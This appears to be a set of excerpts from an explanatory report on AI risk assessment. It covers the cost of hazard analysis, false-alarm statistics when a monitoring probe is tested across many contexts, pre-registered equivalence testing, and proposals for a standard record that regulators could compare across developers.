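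Teams can also spend more where the possible harm is greater, and the EU code lets them keep earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Hazard analysis can take little labor. Mylius cites a trial on the reliability of Google's services in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But as the cost model for case-by-case research showed, checking can still take a lot of work even when AI makes it easy to find a fix.

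Testing many contexts also produces false alarms. If the probe's true accuracy is 98%, it should make about 4 errors in 200 replies. By luck, it will make 8 or more about 5% of the time. In six independent contexts, the probability of at least one such result is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

With 60 contexts, it is about 95%. Model C's 60% score means 80 errors, which is far too many for this explanation. For a smaller drop, the team should collect new examples in that context and see whether the drop returns. The team should also decide in advance how large a drop would matter, because otherwise it can always find some comparison that looks interesting.

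Gringras did this by publishing the main plan before collecting the data, including a rule that two conditions count as equivalent only if the plausible range for the difference between them lies entirely within 2 points of zero. A lack of statistical significance wouldn't establish equivalence, because a small study can miss a large difference. A large study can also detect differences too small to matter. For example, the average drop with each of the two milder scaffolds was 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but still counted as equivalent to using no scaffold. These averages are weak evidence about any one model.

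Regulators have a legitimate worry about this variety, because without standard methods they would have to learn a new one for every company. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU code requires "state of the art" methods for modelling risk without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what they are. The Hazards Forum reports that even in other industries with long experience, different inspectors can reach different conclusions about the same installation, and that safety cases for offshore sites now run to 400 to 800 pages.

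Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify each type of aircraft against stated requirements, rather than using one assessment for every kind of vehicle. A similar compromise for AI would be for a regulator to require the same short record from every developer, listing the versions tested, the use, the hazard, the result in each context and the conditions for expiry. Inspectors could then compare companies that used different tests. They would still need to agree on how much risk is acceptable, for example whether model C may go on sale with notes while its probe gets 40% of replies wrong.
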